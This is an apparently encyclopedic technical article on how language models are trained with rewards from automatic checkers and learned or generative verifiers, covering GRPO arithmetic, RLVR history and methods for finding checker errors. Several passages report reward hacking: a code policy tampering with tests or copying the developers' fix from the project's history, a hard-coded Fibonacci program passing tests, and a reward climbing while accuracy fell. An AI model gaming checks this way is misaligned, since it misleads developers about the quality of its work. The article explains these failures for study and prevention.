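# Generative verifiers and automatically checkable rewards in training language models

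## How a reward signal trains a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict the next token over a very large body of text and then, usually, to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Researchers call the score the reward and the model being trained the policy.

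The source of the reward depends on the task. For a sum, a short program can compare the final answer with the known result. No such program exists for judging the quality of a short story, so developers use a second model. A generative verifier is a judging model that writes out its verdict. Training on rewards from a checking program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models trained successfully with RLVR, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

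### The training loop

Training repeats one cycle many times. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's record of runs on one or a few graphics processors, divides the cycle into six stages:

1. The software draws a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. The policy writes several complete answers to each prompt. Each complete answer is a rollout. The software also records the probability that the policy gave to every token it chose.
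3. A reward function turns each rollout into a number.
4. The algorithm compares the rewards of rollouts that answer the same prompt. How far a rollout's reward lies above or below the average of its group, usually after some rescaling, is its advantage.
5. For every token, the algorithm divides the policy's current probability by the recorded one and multiplies this ratio by the rollout's advantage. It caps the ratio, typically within about 20% of 1, so that no single batch can move the policy far. Many setups add a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from.
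6. The optimizer changes the policy's weights, and the changed policy writes the next batch of rollouts.

Stage 2 takes most of the time because the policy has to generate whole answers token by token. Scoring takes little compute when a program does it, but a significant amount when the scorer is a language model that generates text before giving a score.

The reward in this loop carries little information. A rollout may run to hundreds of tokens, and in the standard setup all of them share one advantage, so a good opening paragraph in a poor story becomes less probable along with the rest of it. The loop also works only on answers the policy already writes, so there is nothing to reinforce if it never writes a good one. In Verma's first serious run, the task was too hard for the model, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

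### GRPO on a group of eight

A reward of 0.7 means little until one knows what to expect on that prompt. It could be a triumph on a hard question or a poor showing on an easy one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early training on human feedback, gets its expectation from a second network, the critic, which predicts the reward and is usually about as large as the policy. DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without the critic. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average as the expectation:

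advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for one mathematics problem, of which two earn reward 1 and six earn 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8 = 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes every token of the two correct answers more probable and every token of the six wrong ones less probable, with about three times as much weight on each correct rollout as on each wrong one. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65 and that of the others −0.38, so the update reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer.

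If all eight rollouts receive the same reward, whether 0 or 1, the mean equals every reward, so every numerator and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, even though the model has produced eight full generations.

Groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. They applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over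 64 attempts. With eight rollouts per group, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with 64 rollouts, 17% would give none. These are estimates from one model's fixed success rates. During training, the share changes as the policy improves, because problems it has mastered also stop giving a signal.

Bay and Yearick also prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update moves the model away from the wrong answers and toward the right ones, with a strength set by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The strength is 0.433 in the worked group, peaks at 0.5 when four of the eight answers are right, and is zero for a silent group. The proof covers only the first update on a fresh batch and leaves out the cap and the drift penalty. Two well-known variants of GRPO handle the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, while DAPO replaces silent groups with newly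 sampled ones.

Verma recommends logging the share of silent groups from the first step, because it can't be determined from the average reward. He nearly stopped a run on competition mathematics in which seventy percent of steps showed zero reward and zero loss, although the groups with mixed results were steadily improving the model throughout.

Graded scores rarely tie exactly, but they create a different problem. Suppose a model that judges stories gives two of them 0.71 and six of them 0.70. The mean is 0.7025 and the standard deviation is 0.00433, so the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if two stories had been right and six wrong. GRPO removes the scale of the reward when it divides by the standard deviation, so a gap of 0.01, which may be pure noise in the judging model, produces a full-sized update. Dr. GRPO skips this division and would give advantages of +0.0075 and −0.0025.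 Graded rewards keep groups informative for longer, but the small differences between scores need to reflect real differences in quality.

### Where the reward comes from

Two example prompts help compare the sources of reward. The first, from Lambert, is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The second is to write a short story in which a man returns a borrowed ladder.

An **automatic checker** is a program that scores an answer by fixed rules. For the sum, the prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box. A regular expression (a text-search pattern) extracts the contents, and the program returns 1 if they equal 77 and 0 otherwise. A more forgiving checker accepts any answer equivalent to the known one. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines its reward this way. For code, the checker doesn't need a known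 solution. It runs the policy's program on test inputs, compares the outputs with the expected ones, and rewards any program that passes. For the story, a checker can count the words and search for "ladder", but it cannot measure whether anyone would want to read the result.

Anything that takes over where fixed rules give out is a learned verifier, a model that scores answers. Three kinds are in common use.

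**A discriminative reward model** outputs a number and nothing else. To build one for stories, developers collect pairs of stories written to the same prompt and have people mark the one they prefer. They then take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952:

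P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Training minimizes −log P(preferred story beats rejected story), averaged over all pairs. If the preferred story scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the model assigns the human choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the preferred story's score above the rejected one's.

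The formula uses only the difference between scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. This doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean from each score. A more serious limit is that giving each story a single number always implies a consistent ranking, which human preferences may not have. The slides that accompany the textbook, *Lecture 8*, list ways preferences depart from the model: they drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular when the choices are complex, and have many dimensions that the score reduces to one.

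For mathematics, developers can train the same architecture on solutions marked correct or incorrect instead of preference pairs. The model then outputs an estimated probability that a solution is correct.

**An LLM judge** is a general-purpose language model that is given the prompt, the answer and an instruction to evaluate the answer. It has no specific training for this task and is the quickest learned verifier to set up. It can grade the story out of ten or pick the better of two stories (a pairwise comparison). For the sum, the instruction may include a reference answer, which has already been accepted as correct.

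**A trained generative verifier** is also a language model that answers in text, but one fine-tuned on examples of verification. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained theirs to work through a solution step by step and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", averaged by default over 32 separately written checks. At that setting, a group of eight rollouts would need 256 checks.

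One example shows how writing out the reasoning can help a verifier. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20% off for the bundle. He saves $34. The solution being checked missed the word "each", so it priced the bundle at $8 and the savings at $42. A discriminative model scored it 0.999. The generative verifier recomputed the bundle at $16 and scored the solution 0.0015. The example is meant to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often this happens. On a harder problem, of a type that neither model had trained on, the generative verifier scored a wrong solution 0.438 and the discriminative model scored it 0.827, a much smaller gap.

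Zhang and colleagues also found that LLM judges were weaker than trained verifiers on reasoning tasks. However, their judge for mathematics was Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is now several generations old, and they tested no task like the ladder story. Fine-tuning a verifier for stories is also difficult because there is no collection of stories with verdicts known to be correct. Developers have to use human preferences or a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, instead.

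### Selecting with a verifier and training on it

Every one of these scorers makes mistakes. A false positive is a bad answer that the checker or verifier accepts, and a false negative is a good answer that it rejects. Both can occur even with the sum. A rollout that counts 9 as a prime and omits 2 and 7 still adds up to 77, so the checker returns 1. A rollout with perfect reasoning that writes "seventy-seven" in the box gets 0 from a checker that compares strings. The verifier's errors on the story are just as real, but they are harder to count because a story is good or bad only in the judgement of the readers whom the verifier stands in for.

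The damage from a verifier's error depends on how the score is used. In best-of-N, the policy writes N answers to a prompt, the verifier scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues tested their verifiers this way on Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to grade-school problems, and selection by the generative verifier raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. Because best-of-N doesn't change the policy, a false positive results in only one bad answer, which the policy would have written anyway. A larger N does make it more likely that the verifier overrates one of the answers, and selection favors overrated answers.

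A verifier's errors matter far more in training than in best-of-N selection, because they feed back into the policy. Suppose a problem is so hard that all eight rollouts are wrong. A perfect checker gives them all the same reward, so the group produces no update. If the verifier wrongly accepts one rollout, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so the group's update comes entirely from the verifier's mistake. In the next round the policy writes answers of that kind a little more often, the verifier accepts more of them, and training reinforces them again. (On an easy problem where all eight rollouts are correct, a single false negative gives a correct answer an advantage of −2.65.) After enough rounds, the verifier is scoring answers quite unlike those on which its developers measured its accuracy. A good best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence that a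 verifier will remain reliable as a training reward.

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. This requires no intent, because the update favours any output that scored above the group's average, whatever the reason. Automatic checkers can be exploited too. Lambert illustrates code checking with a Fibonacci function and three tests, for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A program that returns 0, 1 and 55 for those inputs and wrong answers for all others would earn full reward.

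Lambert and Verma differ in emphasis on how readily this happens under automatic checking. Lambert writes that most RLVR setups for mathematics and code do not use a learned reward model because over-optimization is not much of a problem there. Verma, who works with checkable rewards throughout, expects that if a policy can satisfy a reward in the wrong way, it eventually will, and he reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Both can be right if Lambert means a plain comparison of final answers and Verma means the composite rewards he built for search agents. In either case, a rising reward curve does not prove that the answers are improving, so someone has to measure their quality by other means.

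## Deciding which tasks get an automatic checker and which a learned verifier

Researchers used learned verifiers for mathematics before automatic checkers became the main way to train models on it. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school problems. They had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the known one, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems, they used best-of-N selection, sampling 100 solutions and keeping the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy rose with more samples up to about 400 per problem and then fell, which the researchers suspected was because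 the larger pool contained wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

The labels in that experiment already came from an automatic check. Cobbe and colleagues needed the verifier for new problems, where nobody has supplied the answer. During training the developer has the answer, so they can skip the verifier and use the check itself to reward the policy.

Lambert traces several early attempts to train models using known answers. The self-taught reasoner (STaR) and TRICE, from 2022 and 2023, used them to encourage written reasoning. VinePPO later trained on GSM8K and competition problems with a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness. In Lambert's account, these methods either did not scale as far as later ones or reduced the model's general ability. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 but did not publish how it was rewarded. Two months later, the Allen Institute for AI named the method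 "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in its report on Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert worked on. The team had first planned to call it "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards". That name fits arithmetic problems but not coding tasks, which have many correct solutions.

DeepSeek published its training recipe with R1 in January 2025. Its researchers first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a model trained only to predict text. They used rules to reward correct answers and the required format. They left out neural reward models, both those that score a whole answer and those that score each step, because they had found that such models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would take extra compute and complicate the pipeline.

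This choice applied only to reasoning tasks, but the released R1 also used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. According to the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This evidence is useful because the researchers had tried both approaches, but it concerns reward models of the time and doesn't settle how well a generative verifier with a good rubric would have worked.

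### The case for automatic checkers

DeepSeek's first reason, exploitability, is probably the most important. A learned verifier can lose accuracy as the policy's answers change, while a program that compares a number with 77 works the same way throughout training. In *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on its reasoning model of that name, Microsoft AI found checkable rewards less prone to hacking than learned ones, less sensitive to repeated passes over the same prompts, and useful for stabilizing training.

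The same team also found its policy hacking checkable rewards. The team trained the model to fix bugs in real software and scored each fix by running tests. In some rollouts, the model searched the internet or the project's later history for the original developers' fix. In others, it tampered with the tests. When a checker only compares final answers, a policy can manipulate little besides its answer, but a coding agent has access to a file system and sometimes a network. Automatic checkers therefore have a smaller advantage over learned verifiers for agents than for math problems.

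Cost was DeepSeek's other reason, and it has changed a good deal since. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, priced the grading of medical answers against rubrics with about a dozen criteria each:

| Verifier | Cost per 1,000 answers | Cost for 96,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 | about $12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 | about $9,600 |
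| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | about $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | about $43 |
| GPT oss 20B | $0.08 | about $8 |

A run of 100 steps, with 120 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, needs 96,000 gradings. Lower token prices account for most of the cost gap between the expensive and cheap models that Plesner and colleagues tested, although they also had the two expensive models grade one criterion per call with more reasoning, while the cheap ones graded up to three at once. On their own hardware, Gemma 4 26B would need about 14 hours on one H100 graphics processor to grade the whole run. Numeric comparison still costs almost nothing, and the difference would matter to a laboratory that samples 128 rollouts per problem, since grading a single prompt would then cost about $17 with Opus and 6 cents with Gemma. But cost is no longer much of a reason to choose numeric comparison over a small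 open-weight judge.

Mathematics and code also have many problems with known solutions. Microsoft AI processed millions of textbooks, papers, forum threads and competition archives into more than 5 million training samples in science and mathematics. Most of that work went into making the material checkable. Language models marked where questions and answers began and ended, matched exercises with answer keys printed elsewhere in a book, and discarded questions that had no checkable answer. About 56% of the resulting problems were originally open-ended, 33% asked for a proof and 11% were multiple choice. The team rewrote nearly all the multiple-choice questions because a policy can guess the answers. It rewrote the proofs because a program cannot readily verify a proof, and using a model as the judge would require a stronger one.

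A developer who insists on an automatic checker may have to change the task to fit it. For example, "prove that the sum is 77" might become something like "find the sum", and the policy would then get no reward for the argument that the exercise was meant to teach.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. When its best solver rarely agreed with the key on a problem, Microsoft AI showed a judging model the solver's most common answer and the key's answer in random order, and dropped the problem if the judge preferred the solver's. This learned verifier can still be wrong, but because it runs before training begins, the policy can't learn to exploit its errors.

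Software needed even heavier filtering. The team began with 102 million pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) from GitHub. About 4.87 million had been accepted, included both code and test changes, linked to a reported issue and passed the other early filters. An agent tried to build a working environment for each one, and the team kept those with at least one test that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. The team then ran repeated trials to confirm that an empty answer failed and the known fix passed. This left 265,617 environments, or 5.5% of the 4.87 million.

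Finally, progress is easy to measure when the check used for training can also grade a separate test set. Microsoft AI could follow its model's score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination throughout training. Progress was harder to measure in Plesner and colleagues' work on medical, legal and financial advice. They used three frontier models from different companies to grade the trained policies. Two experts reviewed 50 of one grader's verdicts and found no errors, but that is a small sample, and Plesner and colleagues still describe all three graders as imperfect stand-ins for the truth.

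### Whether trainability follows verifiability

Jason Wei, a researcher who had worked on o1, generalized from these advantages in a July 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. He proposed that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He counted a task as highly verifiable if people agree on what a good answer is and if the check is fast, can run on many answers at once, tracks quality closely, and grades answers on a scale.

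The claim fits the history well as a rough guide, though "proportional" can't be taken literally because verifiability has no unit. Developers can also act on it. Wei points out that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or tests in advance, and Microsoft AI's pipelines do this on a very large scale. For the short story about a borrowed ladder, people don't agree on what counts as good and no quick check tracks quality closely, and it isn't obvious that any amount of preparation would fix these problems.

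The history is a poor test of the claim, though. Laboratories put their effort where they can measure results, so performance on checkable tasks would have improved faster even if they were no easier to train. A better test is to keep the task the same and make the reward uninformative. If the information in the reward causes the improvement, the model should not improve under this training.

Shao and colleagues ran this test in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

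| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the policy's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random gave the Qwen model almost three quarters of the improvement it got from a proper answer key. The same bad rewards often did nothing for Llama and OLMo, two other model families, and that difference is the best clue to why Qwen improved. Before training, Qwen already reasoned by writing Python code, without running it, in about 65% of its answers, and those answers were right more often than the others. After training, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers.

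A random reward can reinforce a model's existing behavior because the training loop caps probability ratios. Random advantages should cancel out on average. But with a cap at 20%, a token with a recorded probability of 0.02 hits the upper limit at 0.024, while a token at 0.9 never hits it, because the limit would be 1.08. The cap limits increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, so the model shifts toward the outputs it already produces most often. When Shao and colleagues removed the cap, the gains from random rewards disappeared. Plesner and colleagues cite two later papers that attribute the effect to this bias from the cap and to contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports direct signs of contamination. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time.

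Rewards still mattered in these results, since the correct reward did best and was the only one that worked reliably across model families. But the results undermine a great deal of evidence from 2025 that rested on Qwen models and familiar benchmarks. Anyone testing a new verifier should compare it with a random reward, on a second model family and on problems newer than the policy's training data, because without that control a rise of twenty points may have nothing to do with the verifier.

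### Whether RLVR adds abilities or surfaces them

If rewards assigned by coin toss can improve a model, the model must already have had the ability. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that gains from training with correct rewards also come largely from abilities the model already had. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Trained models scored higher than their base models at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k rose into the tens or hundreds.

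Two invented problems show how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first in 5% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the policy solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 3.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model has at least a 99% chance of solving each problem, since 1 − 0.98^256 = 0.994, while the trained policy can still solve only the first.

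Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that a base model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They used a language model to judge the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On recent competition problems, the trained model then stayed ahead at large k as well. This result depends on a learned verifier, so the verifier's errors matter too. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained for over 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks and reported success on some problems that the base model failed however many attempts they tried. Verma appears to agree with Yue, since he titled a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

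The disagreement is partly about training length and partly about what counts as a new ability. A base model may occasionally take each step in a long chain but be so unlikely to take them all in one attempt that no realistic number of samples would contain the full chain. Training that makes the chain reliable is formally only sharpening, but for practical purposes it adds a new ability. Lambert describes RLVR as making behaviors that rarely work in the base model robust, and notes that such training seems to have become viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. Both observations suggest that the results depend heavily on the starting model.

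Neither a perfect checker nor a perfect judge helps with a task on which every rollout fails. Microsoft AI keeps problems with pass rates between 10% and 80%. A developer can estimate the pass rate for stories by having people read a few dozen samples. If none are good, better example answers will help more than a better verifier.

### Why interest in learned verifiers returned

Training with automatically checkable rewards had spread widely by 2025, and Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from that year. But checkable problems cover only part of what people ask of a language model. Plesner and colleagues describe research moving from fixed checks toward language models that score answers against weighted rubrics, in medicine, instruction following and other areas with no single correct answer. These judges had also become better and cheaper. Generative verifiers reason before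 giving a verdict, so progress in reasoning models also improves judging.

In August 2025 the technology news site *The Information* reported, in an article on the making of GPT-5, that OpenAI had developed a "universal verifier", a system for checking the quality of a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A few weeks earlier, an experimental OpenAI model had reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote then that the team had developed new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify, but he did not describe a verifier or claim that one model could judge every kind of task. The name, the design and any role in GPT-5 therefore rest on the article, which relied on unnamed sources. Mathematical proofs are long and laborious to grade, but experts largely agree on which ones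 are valid, so success with them is weak evidence that the same techniques would work for judging fiction.

### How laboratories divide the work

Developers who have published their recipes divide tasks in much the same way. For V3.2 (December 2025), DeepSeek used rules to score reasoning and agent tasks, and a generative reward model to score general tasks, with a rubric for each prompt. It kept this division in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the others, it dropped conventional reward models that output a number and used the policy itself as the generative verifier, training the same network with reinforcement learning both to answer and to judge.

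DeepSeek credits having the policy judge its own answers with robust scoring and with needing only a small, diverse set of human annotations, but gives no measured comparison to support those claims. A policy with a blind spot as a writer may well have the same one as a judge. When Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with Qwen3 8B as the judge, the policy ended below its untrained baseline, even though the judge agreed reasonably well with stronger models on a fixed set of answers. That judge was small and had not been trained to grade, so the result is a reason for caution about self-judging but doesn't settle whether DeepSeek's much larger version works.

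A year earlier, Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, had tried to keep a self-judging model's judgments reliable. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a critic that uses rubrics, some of them written to prevent reward hacking, to compare pairs of the model's own answers. The researchers keep training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgment there will carry over to open-ended tasks. They acknowledge that their rubrics may favor confident answers where doubt would be appropriate. Checkable tasks can't easily correct that bias, because a correct answer to a sum is correct however confidently it is stated.

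Microsoft AI gives the most detailed account of a mixture. For science and mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, by a symbolic algebra program or by an AI judge, and for competitive programming it runs tests. Agents earn rewards from tests or from the final state of a database, with AI feedback on matters such as whether the model understood the request. For helpfulness the team combines three sources:

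- A reward model trained on human ratings from 1 to 5. It reads several answers to a prompt together and writes the scores as text. Because the first score is the least noisy, the team runs the model once for each answer, rotating the order so that every answer comes first once, and takes the probability of a 5 as the reward.
- AI judges, usually with a rubric, which the team can adjust without collecting new human ratings.
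- Programs for any instruction that a program can check, such as a limit of ten words.

The programs also counteract a side effect of the judges' rubric feedback, which tended to make answers longer. The team determined an acceptable length range for each prompt and penalized answers outside it. A range works better than a plain length penalty, which the policy could minimize by writing almost nothing.

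Such rewards have different scales, so if they were added together, the one with the largest spread would dominate. For some prompts, Microsoft AI instead ranks the rewards and uses a lower-ranked one only when all rollouts in the group tie on the one above it. Suppose the ladder story has a limit of 200 words and five of eight rollouts respect it. Those five get an advantage of +0.77 and the other three get −1.29, regardless of how well they are written. If all eight respect the limit, the reward model's scores determine the advantages, so a group that would otherwise provide no training signal is still useful. The drawback is that in a mixed group, a well-written story of 201 words gets a lower advantage than a dull one of 199.

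Other requirements work as gates. An answer that breaks the safety policy receives the lowest possible reward, whatever its other scores. The team had found that a weighted average of the scores could still be positive for such an answer.

Laboratories can also keep the rewards apart by training separate models. Microsoft AI trains one specialist for scientific reasoning, one for agents, and one for helpfulness and safety, then merges them into one model. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a related method, in which a single student model learns from specialist teachers, some of them trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* uses more than ten such teachers. The student learns to match the teachers' token probabilities on text it generates itself, so developers don't have to weigh a reward for literary quality against one for correct arithmetic.

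### Matching the reward to the task

Few tasks belong entirely to one type, so the developer should split a task into parts, as with the ladder story and its word limit, and choose a reward for each part. It makes sense to start with the check that is most rigid and takes the least compute, as long as it doesn't change what the task requires.

| Property of the task, or of one part of it | Suitable reward | Example | Likely weakness |
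| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One short correct answer, already known | Program that compares answers | Sum of the primes below 20 | Rewards a right answer reached by bad reasoning |
| Many correct solutions, and the result can run | Tests, or a comparison of final states | Bug fix, booking made by an agent | Incomplete tests, or an agent that finds the solution elsewhere |
| Known answer, but many ways to word it | Learned verifier with a reference answer | Explanation of a physical effect | Accepts fluent answers that differ in substance |
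| Explicit limit inside an open-ended request | Program for the limit, learned verifier for the rest | Story under 200 words | Policy meets the letter of the limit |
| Experts can agree on separate criteria | Generative verifier with a rubric | Medical advice | Criteria omit something important |
| Readers can choose between answers but can't list criteria | Reward model trained on preferences, or pairwise comparison | Style of a short story | Drifts toward whatever the judges overrate |
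| A requirement that no other merit can offset | Gate applied before all other rewards | Safety policy | A false alarm wipes out a good answer's reward |
| No rollout ever succeeds | None yet: easier prompts or example answers first | Proof far beyond the policy | Every update comes from the verifier's errors |

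## Writing an automatic checker and finding its errors

The first version of a program that scores part of a task may be only a few lines long. Most of the work is finding the good answers it rejects and the bad ones it accepts, because the policy trains on both kinds of mistake.

### Comparing final answers

A mathematics checker extracts the final answer from the rollout, cleans up the text and checks whether the result is equivalent to the reference answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a typical design that compares the two strings first, then their numerical values within a small tolerance, and finally uses a computer algebra program to compare the expressions. An answer that this kind of checker accepts almost certainly equals the reference. But the checker ignores everything before the final answer, so a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct derivation,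 and it cannot detect errors in the reference.

Any of these steps can make the checker reject a correct answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that parsing the reference answer can change the expression, and that the popular Math-Verify library can misjudge problems with several answers.

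Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give a simple example of a checker rejecting a correct answer. Each of seven islands has treasure with probability 1/5, and the task is to find the probability that exactly four do. An exact-match checker rejected a model's answer of 0.028672, although it exactly equals the reference answer, 448/15625.

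Suppose this happens in a group of eight rollouts, four of which are correct. Three of the correct rollouts give the fraction and one gives the decimal. A perfect checker would give each correct rollout an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The strict checker returns three 1s and five 0s, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8 = 0.484. The three fraction answers each get an advantage of +1.29. The decimal answer gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77, the same as the four wrong answers, so the update pushes the policy away from a correct solution.

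If the decimal had been the only correct answer in the group, the eight zeros would have given no signal. False negatives are therefore especially harmful on hard problems. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based checker's verdicts with those of language models during GRPO training. Early in training, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of prompts, and the language models found none for 35%.

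A policy can learn to work around a checker's consistent formatting errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected English. Stating the required format in the prompt or fixing the checker is more efficient than letting the policy adapt.

Published error rates for rule-based mathematics checkers look inconsistent because they are percentages of different things. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth after comparing a sample with human judgments.

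| Source | What the percentage counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | Correct answers that the checker rejected, averaged over four datasets | 14% |
| Huang and colleagues | The same, on the harder Skywork-OR1 dataset | 22% |
| Cai and colleagues | Correct but rejected answers, out of all answers to 500 MATH problems | 10.4% |
| Xu and colleagues | Correct answers, out of those the checker had rejected | 38.5% |
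| Xu and colleagues | Correct but rejected rollouts, out of all rollouts in GRPO training | about 20% |

Nearly all the errors were correct answers that the checkers rejected. Over 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted in Huang and colleagues' test were correct, and Cai and colleagues' checker accepted no wrong answers. Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers rejected more correct answers as the models got stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. On general science questions, the checkers accepted fewer than 60% of correct answers.

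The effect on the trained policy was smaller than one might expect from these rates. When Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck the rejected answers, the policy's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. For short numerical answers, a rule-based checker with some false negatives is still a reasonable choice. The case for a model-based verifier is stronger when answers are harder to check, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also reports.

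### Finding the checker's errors before training

Xin's method for finding errors needs no human labels and no graphics processor. It takes known answers and rewrites them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. If the checker rejects a rewritten answer, that is a false negative. The method also tests for false positives by adding 1 to the known answer and seeing whether the checker still accepts it.

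Xin applied 43 such changes to 4,990 answers and ran four checkers on the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Two configurations of Math-Verify accepted the fewest, at 53.8% and 79.9%. In the default configuration, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, often a full stop or a line break after the answer, and a few lines of code could fix most of these.

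One checker also produced false positives that an average error rate would have hidden. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected answers that were off by one when the reference was below 10,000 but accepted them when the reference was 10,000 or more. A policy trained on counting problems with large answers would get full reward for counts that were off by one.

Models don't produce all these variations equally often, so 53.8% doesn't estimate how well a checker would do in training. Developers also need to read rejected answers from their own policy. Xu and colleagues had two language models review the rejections and counted an answer as correct only if both judged it correct. When they read 200 of those answers themselves, they found one mistake. They traced most false negatives to natural language in the answer or the reference, a problem that Xin's symbolic rewrites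 mostly don't test.

### Running tests

Passing a test suite shows that a program gives the expected results on the inputs tested. The program may still fail on other inputs, and its security, speed and readability remain unchecked unless someone wrote tests for them.

Test suites are often too weak. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests 80-fold for HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, lowered measured success by up to 19.3–28.9%. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that an extended suite rejected, but only about half of those were wrong on inspection, so the extended suite had also rejected correct samples.

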